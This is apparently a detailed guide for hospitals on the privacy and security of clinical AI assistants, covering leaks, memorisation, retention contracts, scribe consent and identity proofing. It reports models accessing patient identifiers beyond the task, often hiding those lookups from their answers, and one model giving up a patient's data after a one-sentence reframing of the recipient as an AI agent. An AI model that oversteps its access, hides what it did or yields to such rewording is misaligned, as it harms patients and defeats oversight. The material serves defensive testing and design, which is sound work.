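The chatbot usually deflected direct requests for its hidden instructions, but the website was already sending those instructions to every visitor's browser. The researchers could also reconstruct all eight of the chatbot's source documents and read the 1,000 most recent conversations, which went back several months. According to its published description, the chatbot didn't store chat histories. The developers took it offline after the researchers reported the problem in April 2026.

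Testing only the chatbot's answers would have missed this. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend requiring a login for all stored data, keeping the configuration on the server, sending the browser only the answer and its citations, and having outsiders test the application before launch. Larger organisations make similar mistakes. TechRadar's *World’s largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages* describes an open server at Unimed, where security researchers intercepted more than 140,000 messages from patients' chats with its AI chatbot and with doctors.

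### Notes repeated by a trained model

An LLM assistant can memorise patient records if its model is trained on them, but not by reading them in its prompt. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested this risk by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients at 192 US family practices. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

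The table gives the AUROC for identifying six sensitive diagnoses from these notes. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
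| The same, plus the name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The details in the last row could all appear in an appointment reminder. When the model was given them, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained at least one passage copied from the patient's real notes. To check that the model wasn't just guessing from age and sex, the researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in its training data. The average AUROC was 0.22 higher for the patients whose notes were. With less information about the patient, the two groups' scores were almost the same.

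The scores cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis at all. For abortion and HIV, about a third of the notes did, averaged over all the levels of knowledge tested. When the model wrote that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the test patients had had one. In the whole training group, 7.8% had, and at that rate the same error rates would make the model right about 80% of the time.

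The experiment shows that a model can leak in this way, but its leak rates don't apply to commercial chatbots. The notes still contained names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had none of the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. That training might suppress copying or make the model more likely to answer an attacker. A hospital should ask whether the vendor's model was trained on clinical notes and, if so, whether those notes identified patients.

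### Extracting text and identifying a patient

A convincing note with a name on it may be entirely invented, so testers have to compare the text with the original records before they call it extraction. Even a match may reveal little. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, 36% of the copied text in the appointment-details test was template wording, such as lists of normal findings, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

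Extracted text harms a patient when someone can connect it to that person and learns something new. The attacker in that study started with the patient's name, so a correct diagnosis disclosed information about a known person. The 1,000 chatbot conversations were real but contained no direct identifiers, and the researchers didn't try to identify anyone. Some of the patients might still be recognisable from what they wrote.

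An attacker may be able to learn a patient's likely diagnosis without seeing any text from the record. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes attacks that infer only whether a person's record is in a collection. If the collection belongs to an HIV clinic, the presence of a record reveals a probable diagnosis.

The Ontario and Johns Hopkins leaks involved named patients and required no technical attack. For most hospitals, fixing calendar invitations and staff uploads is probably more urgent than defending against memorisation.

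### Removing identifiers

De-identification removes names, numbers, dates and other details that could identify a patient. It is most useful before someone trains a model or analyses many records. The software misses some of these details, and small error rates add up. If it has a 99% chance of removing each identifier, independently of the others, a note with 20 identifiers has an 18% chance of keeping at least one.

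Removing every explicit identifier would still leave some risk. Ronaghi and colleagues cite evidence that occupation, place, family relationships and a long medical history can still identify people, and that removal works less well for some demographic groups. For example, a hypothetical note about a small town's only vet, who has triplets and a rare cancer, could omit her name and her neighbours would still recognise her. Removing only names gives even less protection. The Weill Cornell data had no names but did include record numbers, which anyone with access to the hospital's systems could presumably look up.

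A live assistant often doesn't need identifiers either. The software can leave the name and address out of the prompt and add them to the finished letter.

### Setting access by the user's own rights

If an assistant reads patient records through one account with wide access, a receptionist could ask it for psychiatric notes that he isn't allowed to open in the record system. The software should run each search with the access rights of the person asking, and remove forbidden entries before passing the results to the LLM. This only works if people use their own logins.

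Telling the LLM to withhold data is much less reliable. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model with a data policy in its prompt refused a request for a patient's details. When the researchers changed one sentence to say that the recipient was another AI agent, the model disclosed all nine items, including the diagnosis and insurance number. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a small change in wording can defeat a policy.

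A user's access rights can also be broader than the task requires. US law generally limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary, but exempts treatment. A hospital that wants to limit its assistant to the data each task requires has to set that rule itself.

### Testing with planted records

Testers can check whether an assistant follows such a rule by putting a unique marker, or canary, in the identifying details of invented patients and tracing where it goes. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 such trials with five models and 100 invented records. Some tasks needed the patient's identity, while others needed only clinical facts. The trials also varied the strictness of the privacy policy in the prompt and the pressure in the user's request.

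The table covers the clinical tasks, which required no identifiers, under the three strictest of the four policies. In a hidden lookup, the model retrieved the identifiers but left the marker out of its answer.

| Model | Trials with a needless lookup | Trials with a hidden lookup |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
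| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the requests were designed to provoke a lookup, so these rates would overstate how often needless lookups happen in everyday use. The first three models made a needless lookup in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials with a plain request, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that someone had approved the access. Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of their needless lookups left no trace in the answer, so a reviewer who read only answers would have missed them. A hidden lookup puts the identifiers in the prompt, from which they can reach a log, the assistant's memory or a later tool call, even if they haven't yet been disclosed to another person.

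Lee and colleagues also tested a gate that judged each lookup proposed by DeepSeek before the software ran it. With DeepSeek as its own judge, the gate let through 12 of 1,356 needless lookups and blocked 48 of 3,832 necessary ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it let through none and blocked 22. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but only because it used the researchers' own labels for the tasks. The two LLM judges also had an advantage because they were given the criterion behind those labels. A hospital that knows the task in advance can leave out the identity tool.

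A hospital can run a similar test on a copy of its own system:

1. Give each invented patient a unique marker and an unusual clinical fact, because software that searches for the exact marker will miss a paraphrase.
2. Ask questions as a doctor, a receptionist and another patient, and include some false claims of approval.
3. Search for the planted details in the tool log, the prompt, the saved memory, outgoing calls and the answer. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) likewise counts how often an agent opens a planted file separately from how often the facts reach another user's memory.
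4. Include tasks that need identifiers. Under one policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups it should have made.
5. Try to reach stored conversations without logging in.

A person should confirm each apparent leak. In a test in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an assistant was asked about one patient, and its memory supplied another patient's laboratory results. An LLM judge wrongly flagged the answer as mentioning those results. A hospital would still need to repair the memory, because the next answer might include them.

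## Settling what the provider may keep

Even if nothing leaks, an assistant sends patients' information to other companies, which may store it. An AI scribe's vendor, for example, may send the transcript to a model provider, and both may rent storage from a cloud company. The hospital often has a contract only with the vendor, so it has to ask the vendor what the other two keep.

The data remain until every copy is deleted. If a vendor deletes transcripts after seven days but keeps each backup for 35, and the model provider keeps its own log for 30, the last copy is a backup made on day seven. It lasts until day 42, five weeks after the vendor's advertised deletion.

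### Questions for each kind of data

The contract should state, for each kind of data the provider holds, how long and where it is kept, who may read it, whether it is used to train models, and what could override its deletion.

| Data | Detail to settle |
|---|---|
| Audio | Whether deletion follows transcription or the doctor's signature |
| Transcripts | Whether they stay with the vendor after the note reaches the record |
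| Prompts | Which companies receive them, since a prompt may include pages from the patient's record |
| Outputs | What happens to drafts that nobody signs |
| Safety logs | Whether they contain the patient's words or only scores, and whether staff read flagged text |
| User feedback | Whether a "thumbs down" sends the provider the whole conversation |
| Backups | How long a deleted item survives there, and whether restoring a backup brings it back |

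Providers can keep data submitted with feedback longer than they keep ordinary conversations. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic deleted consumer prompts within 90 days but kept data submitted with feedback for ten years. A hospital can avoid this by switching off the feedback buttons.

A provider may store data in one country and process them in another, so both locations need checking. OpenAI lets approved API customers store data in the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, but it may process and temporarily store prompts elsewhere. In the United States and Europe, it offers both local storage and local processing. Even locally stored data may be open to foreign access. *Off the Record*, a July 2026 report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, points out that US disclosure law applies to data held by US cloud companies.

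The group also reviewed the published terms of seven scribe vendors that sell in Australia. Most let clinics adjust how long the vendor keeps notes, and most or all said they discarded audio once they had transcribed it. Many said they trained AI on personal information, though some used only de-identified or combined data. Two of the seven answered the group's questions. One of them, Heidi Health, confirmed in writing that it doesn't use consultation data to fine-tune language models, even after removing identifiers. A hospital should include a promise like that in its contract.

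Discarding audio immediately limits what an intruder could steal, but auditors need the recordings to check the notes. As a compromise, a hospital can keep recordings from a random sample of patients who agree, and hold them in its own storage until the audit is finished.

### Consumer, business and zero-retention accounts

A doctor can use the same model through a personal account, a hospital workspace or a product that connects to it through an API (the interface other software uses to access a model). The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Its main sources are Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) and data documentation.

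| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Removes deleted chats within 30 days; users choose whether their chats train models | Removes deleted chats within 30 days; 2025 terms allowed up to five years if the user permitted training |
| Enterprise chat | Keeps content until the contract ends, unless the customer sets a shorter period or a user deletes it | Keeps content for at least 30 days with the most capable models |
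| Standard API | Keeps safety logs for up to 30 days; some features store content until the customer deletes it | Deletes prompts and answers within 30 days, except in features such as file storage |
| Zero-retention API | Keeps no prompts or answers, for approved customers and eligible features | Offers this for older models, and temporarily to some customers for newer ones |

Both companies may keep data longer to comply with the law or deal with misuse. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in.

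Whether zero retention is available can depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models for which it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule also applies to customers who buy the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic describes the exemption from this rule as a temporary option for eligible customers, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic is preparing a replacement that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

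OpenAI committed to keeping zero data retention available in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It is introducing software that looks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. However, its terms let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It would then keep either encrypted content that staff normally can't read or flagged content that they can read, depending on the arrangement.

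A scribe vendor that moves to a newer model may therefore have to give up zero data retention, and no one could tell from the notes that this had happened. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to retention as well as to the model.

### What zero retention leaves out

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. In OpenAI's version, some data can still remain:

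- Scores, dates and counts from automated safety checks, which OpenAI may keep indefinitely. They exclude the patient's words.
- Images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review. A hospital that sends clinical photographs of children should ask what happens after a false alarm.
- Content in features outside the agreement, such as uploaded files and stored conversations, which can stay until the customer deletes it.
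- Encrypted working data, which can stay for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model.
- Anything the assistant sends to another company's tool, where that company's terms apply.

The agreement also covers only the model provider. The scribe vendor may still store every transcript and note in its own system.

Under zero retention, the hospital can't get the prompt and the answer from the model provider if a patient is harmed. It therefore needs its own logs, with its own limits on access and storage time.

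### The contracts in the United States and Europe

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires a US hospital to have a business associate agreement with the provider. The agreement limits what the provider may do with patient data and makes it responsible for protecting them, but it doesn't have to require zero retention. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps health customers' API data for its standard period (Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*).

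Under the November 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, for example, OpenAI may use patient data to provide the service, manage its own business and meet legal duties. It must hold subcontractors to the same restrictions and report breaches "promptly", though the text gives no number of days. When the contract ends, OpenAI certifies that it has returned or destroyed the data, but only if the customer asks in writing.

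The addendum caps OpenAI's liability at $1 million or three times the past year's fees, whichever is greater. For a breach affecting 3,182 patients, as many as at Johns Hopkins Bayview, $1 million would be about $314 per patient. The customer has to test the service for accuracy, match each answer to the right patient and obtain any consent the law requires.

OpenAI's March 2026 guide excludes ChatGPT Business and the consumer versions (Free, Plus and Pro) from the agreement. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists covered products such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, but excludes some of their optional features, including a memory that draws on past chats. Anthropic covers chat in its Enterprise plan only after the account's owner switches on the HIPAA setting, and doesn't cover data that a connector sends to another company. Some uncovered features still work, so an administrator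 should disable them rather than rely on staff to remember the list.

In Europe, the hospital is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is a processor acting for it. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that binds the processor to the hospital's documented instructions and covers security, subcontractors and audits. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. A provider that trains models on transcripts for its own purposes is probably acting as a controller and would need its own legal basis for that training.

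Here too, the contract may depend on the product. According to *ChatGPT API vs Consumer Tiers*, a blog post, OpenAI offers an Article 28 agreement with ChatGPT Enterprise but doesn't include one in the standard Team plan.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers also brought claims. They argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show people using the chatbot to read paid articles. At a hearing in January 2025, Judge Ona Wang suggested that users who heard about the case might delete such conversations, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* (2025). In May, she ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

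OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out which accounts the order affected.

| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API without a zero-retention agreement | API features used under a zero-retention agreement |

OpenAI objected that the order was too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. Judge Wang refused to reconsider the order at that stage. Dataconomy reports that Judge Stein also rejected OpenAI's arguments and noted that the company's own terms allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons.

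OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under a deal that the court approved on 9 October (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September in a secure system, that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and that it wasn't handing them to anyone "at this time".

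Suppose a US doctor pasted a case summary into a personal ChatGPT Plus account on 1 June 2025 and deleted it that evening. OpenAI would normally have erased it by about 1 July, but the order required the company to keep it, even after the October deal.

Hospitals were better protected if their staff used only the services their contract covered. The 2024 addendum named two eligible services, the zero-retention API and ChatGPT Enterprise, and both were exempt from the preservation order. The API had no stored conversations to preserve, but Enterprise did, and it was exempt only because the court said so on 27 May. OpenAI's current agreement also covers API features that store files and conversations, so a similar order could now apply to patient data stored under the contract.

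A hospital's contract can't prevent a court order, but it can require the provider to notify the hospital of any legal demand for its data, where the law allows, so that the hospital has a chance to object. The hospital can also choose shorter retention periods, which leave less data for an order to preserve.

### Consent to recording

A contract with the provider doesn't show that the patient agreed to the recording. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over its use of the AI scribe Abridge. According to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review, he says a clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent and that he found out by reading his notes. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before someone records it.

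The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he says is false. de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports that the complaint makes the same allegation about other patients' notes. According to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, by the vendor Glacis, the clinic allegedly told him that the audio would stay on Abridge's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could remove it sooner.

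ArcaMax reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation and that Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the allegations. In July 2026, Digital Rights Watch still described the case as a potential class action. Patients filed a similar suit in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian organisations that use Abridge (TechTarget).

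A false consent statement could come from a template, a clinician's habit or a hallucination. An Australian father told Digital Rights Watch that he learned a GP was using a scribe during his young son's visit only when the GP began saying things that seemed addressed to nobody. The note he later received contained a statement that he had consented.

The group also examined 60 medical providers that it identified as scribe users, many of them through customer lists on vendors' websites. Only four had a privacy policy that explained the scribe, and 13 had no privacy policy on their website. The sample wasn't random. A clinic may also ask every patient for consent aloud without mentioning the scribe in its policy, so the counts measure written disclosure rather than how many patients consented.

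Some clinics ask for consent but don't accept a refusal. A Melbourne psychiatrist told new patients who declined the scribe to get a referral elsewhere, and patients at another clinic couldn't complete the booking form without agreeing. A patient who has waited months for a psychiatrist has little choice. Digital Rights Watch considers the psychiatrist's form unlawful because Australian privacy law requires consent to be voluntary, though this is the group's interpretation, not a court's.

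Pressure to agree can also affect care. The group warns that patients who know they are being recorded may not mention domestic violence, drug use or sexual health. Comparing the note with the recording wouldn't reveal what the patient held back.

Staff should ask for the patient's consent before the recording starts. They should name the vendor and explain what it keeps, for how long, and whether it trains models on the conversation. They should ask about training separately, so that a patient can accept the note and refuse the training. A patient who says no should get the same appointment with a note written in the usual way, and one who changes their mind should be able to have the recording stopped and deleted.

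The consent field should stay blank until a staff member enters the patient's answer, and the scribe should not have permission to fill it in. Staff can also ask the patient to confirm the answer once the recording has begun, so that an auditor can check the field against the recording while the audio exists.

An absence of refusals is a warning sign. If 5% of patients would refuse when asked, the chance of no refusals in 100 visits is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A clinic that records 100 consents in a row should check whether staff are asking patients.

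## Confirming who the patient is

Suppose someone calls a hospital pretending to be the 74-year-old woman from the discharge example. The caller knows her date of birth, the day she went home and the names of her medicines, and asks the hospital's assistant to send her test results to a new number. If the assistant agrees, the other limits on who may read her record will not have protected those results.

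People could impersonate patients before generative AI, and a former partner may already know the answers to all the identity questions. Generative models make impersonation easier for strangers. *The emerging risk of AI enabled healthcare fraud* (2026) reports that three to five seconds of audio is enough for a convincing voice clone. In a video visit, an impostor can alter their face or show a forged identity document. An LLM can turn a stolen record into a written message that mentions the right clinic, drug and symptoms. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, warns that scammers already combine leaked and public data to personalise calls to patients. A caller could use the same details to deceive a clinic.

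An impostor may want the record itself, perhaps for blackmail or a custody dispute, or a prescription to take or sell. Others may want insurance payments for care that nobody received. Even a harmless-looking change to contact details can give an impostor all of these, because later verification codes, results and calls go to the wrong person.

### Incidents, and what they involved

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using a cloned voice or altered video to pose as a particular patient and deceive a clinic. The closest documented cases are US criminal charges over faked consent. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2025) describes a call centre that allegedly obtained Medicare numbers by theft and deception. The call centre then claimed that patients had agreed to receive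 Covid-19 test kits and other products, and allegedly used AI to fake some of the consent for the kits. Suppliers and laboratories claimed about $703 million and received at least $418 million.

The office's *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a man allegedly gave laboratories fake recordings of patients accepting test kits. The laboratories billed Medicare about $342 million and received about $240 million. Prosecutors say the supplier of the recordings told him that AI had generated them.

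Both cases are allegations, and the sums cover all the disputed claims, not just those with AI-generated consent. The recordings were also used as documentation, so nobody had to keep up the deception in a live conversation with a nurse.

Evidence of live calls comes mainly from a vendor. Pindrop, which sells voice-detection software, describes an unnamed healthcare finance company where voice bots probed the telephone menus, extracted account information and then moved on to staff. It counted 4,500 calls and $18 million in account value exposed, rather than stolen. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, reported in June 2026 that the insurer Highmark was starting to see AI-assisted fraud, but that the health system UPMC and the state's Medicaid agency had not seen a significant number of attempts.

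Warnings go further than these incidents. *Generative AI-driven synthetic media risks in digital health* argues that telemedicine increases exposure to manipulated video and speech. But Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, mainly discuss faked doctors, and they found little evidence linking medical deepfakes to clinical harm. Staff are also an easier target for criminals. Jones (2026), in *Threat groups ramp up social-engineering attacks against healthcare sector*, reports recent attacks in which callers tricked workers into giving up their login details. One staff login can open thousands of records, so a hospital that strengthens its checks on patients should also protect its IT helpdesk.

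### Recognising a cloned voice

Laboratory studies show that staff can't reliably tell real voices from fake ones by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about whether recordings were real or fake. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 study, but only 64.1% of the real voices, down from 72.7%. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at spotting fakes. They did worst on fakes from commercial voice services, recognising 61.3%. A machine detector was right 94.5% of the time.

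Knowing the patient may not help much in detecting a clone of their voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly recognised a clone of a familiar professor's voice in 37% of cases. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises another in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Results vary with the recordings and the task. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored below chance.

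Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 calls, ten of them with cloned voices. Staff who performed like the listeners in the largest study would recognise about seven of the clones but also suspect about 3,590 genuine callers. A detector that was right 94.5% of the time on both kinds of voice would catch about nine clones and flag about 550 genuine callers, so 98% of its alarms would be false. The detector might do worse on a poor telephone line or a new kind of clone.

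Even a perfect detector would only show whether a voice is synthetic. It would flag a patient who asks for her own results through a communication device, but not a neighbour who asks for them in a natural voice. A clinic can run an extra check when the detector flags a call, but it needs another way to establish who is calling.

### Identity proofing

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides identity proofing into three steps. The service collects enough information to single out one person, checks that the applicant's identity evidence is genuine and accurate, and then checks that the evidence belongs to the applicant. A stolen driving licence would pass the second step but should fail the third.

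The guidelines define three identity assurance levels (IALs).

| Level | What it adds | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence, with details checked against a reliable source | Mass automated enrolment and invented identities |
| IAL2 | More or stronger evidence, and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | Stolen or crudely forged evidence, and targeted attacks |
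| IAL3 | An on-site session with a trained member of staff, and a biometric such as a face image or fingerprint | Advanced forgery and deception |

An applicant can reach IAL2 remotely, but remote checks are open to injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds forged video directly into the software instead of holding something up to the camera. Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation. In a live video session, staff must also ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as pass an object in front of their face. The guidelines acknowledge that checks for a live face and a physically present document don't stop every injection attack.

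After a successful check, the service must notify the person at a validated address or telephone number and explain how to dispute the check. If an impostor enrols as the woman in the example, a letter to her home gives her a chance to object. Highmark's head of financial investigation told TribLive that some of the company's best fraud reports come from members.

### Logging in and calling back

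Identity proofing happens once, when the patient enrolls. At later visits, she has to show that she is the same person. Questions about her date of birth or last appointment are a poor check because an impostor could get the answers from a data leak. A key bound to her device is much stronger, and it works in four steps.

1. At enrolment, her phone creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key in protected hardware and gives the clinic the public one.
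2. When she logs in, the clinic's server sends a new random number.
3. She approves the login with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone uses the private key to sign the number together with the website's address.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key.

If a patient is on a fake website, her phone signs the fake address and the real server rejects the result. A fake site can pass a typed code on to the real one, so the login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) doesn't count typed codes as resistant to phishing. NIST also restricts codes sent over the telephone network. A service that uses them must explain the risk and offer an alternative.

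Some keys sync between a person's devices, which makes a lost phone less of a problem. Synced keys still resist fake websites, but someone who takes over the syncing account may obtain a copy. The clinic should require new identity proofing or a visit to replace a lost key, because the key adds very little protection if a caller can register a new one by reporting a lost phone and giving a date of birth.

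Many patients will still telephone. Staff can check who is calling by hanging up and ringing the number already in the record, never one the caller supplies. Caller ID isn't proof of identity, because callers can falsify it. A call-back fails if an impostor has already changed the number in the record or taken over the line, or if the wrong member of the household answers. To guard against a changed number, the record should show when each number last changed, and staff should use the previous number if the change is recent.

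### Matching the check to the request

If a clinic demands the strictest check for everything, patients will give up on asking simple questions. NIST doesn't assign levels to particular clinical requests, so the following grades are one reasonable way to apply its guidelines.

| Request | What an impostor could do | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | Very little, if the assistant doesn't open the record | No identity check |
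| Viewing results | Learn a diagnosis | Proofing at IAL2 and login with a device-bound key; by telephone, a call-back |
| Changing an address or telephone number | Receive later codes, results and call-backs | A new login, confirmation through the old contact details, notice to old and new, and several days before staff use the new number for call-backs |
| Renewing a medicine | Obtain the drug, or use up the patient's supply | A new login, a match with a current prescription, the usual clinical approval, and notice to the patient; a clinician handles controlled drugs |

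A change of address needs one of the strictest checks because the other checks depend on it, so clinics should not treat it as clerical work. The delay is hard on a patient who has just moved or lost her old phone, so staff need a way to confirm her identity in person and end it early. Urgent advice should never wait for these checks, because a caller with chest pain needs an ambulance whoever she is.

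The LLM shouldn't decide whether a caller has passed the identity check. A persuasive story might convince it, just as a false claim of approval led some models to look up identifiers they didn't need. The login system should log the result of the check, and the software should keep the tools that access patient records locked until it logs a pass.

### Patients' own agents

Personal AI agents can now send messages, book appointments and fill in forms through the accounts their users connect. If the woman in the example asks her agent to collect her results, it may phone the clinic in a synthetic voice or log in with her password at three in the morning. Both look like an attack, although she has authorised them. The clinic would shut out patients like her if it blocked all automated access, but it would let impostors in if it accepted any software that had the password.

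Identity proofing can't settle this by itself, because in the NIST guidelines "person" means only a human being. The clinic can verify who the patient is and then let her give the agent its own access. She logs in with her key, and the clinic's website shows the access the agent has requested. She might allow it to read blood results and book appointments for 30 days. The server then issues the agent a token, a digital pass that lists the patient, the agent, the permitted actions and the expiry date. The agent never receives her password, the log shows whether she or the agent acted, and she can cancel the token without changing her own login.

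| | Delegation | Shared password | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the patient agreed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the clinic's log shows | The agent, acting for the patient | The patient | The patient |
| What the software can do | Only what she allowed | Everything she can | Everything she can |

Without delegated access, the last two columns look the same in the log. The number of automated calls is also a weak measure of fraud. Pindrop told TribLive that some customers had seen 15,000 bot calls in a couple of months, but that figure doesn't show how many came from fraudsters.

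Hospitals face a similar problem with agents they run themselves. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes an executive of the security company Imprivata who suggests giving an agent credentials that let it do one task for a limited time. The same limits suit a patient's agent, because it may misread her request or follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

For a change of address or a renewal, the clinic should ask the patient to confirm the exact request on her own device. An emailed code isn't enough, since an agent connected to her inbox can read it. NIST's rules on "authentication intent" describe the right kind of confirmation, which requires the person to respond explicitly, such as by pressing a button on a security key.

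A daughter who manages her mother's appointments should have her own login with limited rights. Staff should talk to the patient alone before granting a relative access, because a controlling partner can pressure the patient into agreeing. Identity checks don't detect this pressure, since the person logging in is the patient.

### Patients who can't pass

Strict checks turn away genuine patients. At the weakest performance Temoshok and colleagues allow, automated software may reject 10% of genuine documents, and face comparison may fail 1% of rightful owners. If those failures are independent, 1,000 genuine patients would produce

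1,000 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) = 109

failures at the first attempt. Good products should do better and many patients will succeed on a second try, but the calculation leaves out everyone with no document or suitable phone. The guidelines list people likely to need help, including older and disabled people, homeless people, children and victims of identity theft.

There are several alternative ways to confirm a patient's identity. IAL2 has a route without biometrics. A trusted referee, trained by the service to judge unusual cases, can consider other evidence, such as proof of a recent name change. An applicant reference, such as a relative or social worker, can vouch for the patient but must first pass an identity check at the same level or higher. A clinic can also enrol patients during an ordinary visit, when staff can compare the person with the record and help set up the key.

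Utah's prescription pilot has strong identity checks but a weak alternative. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires identity proofing at IAL2, partly to stop one person from getting extra refills through several accounts. Software must check that the name on the photographed pill bottle label matches the verified identity. The pilot also bans controlled substances, which makes it less useful to someone who wants drugs to sell. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that patients upload an identity document and a selfie. The selfie matters because someone who lives with the patient could photograph both her licence and her pill bottle.

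If the software can't identify a patient or match the name, however, the agreement requires it to turn the patient away and give them an email address for technical support. A recently married woman whose bottle is still in her old name could run out of tablets while she waits for a reply. A trained referee could compare her marriage certificate with the label, and a clinician could decide whether she needs a short supply in the meantime.

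Impostors will also try these alternative routes, so a hospital should test them as well as the main one. Testers can pose as invented patients whose dates of birth and recent appointments they know, and ask staff to replace a lost key or change an address. The hospital should count how many testers get through and how many genuine patients fail the check, with the patient figures broken down by age, disability and language. If it counts only the testers, a check that turns away more genuine patients could look like an improvement.
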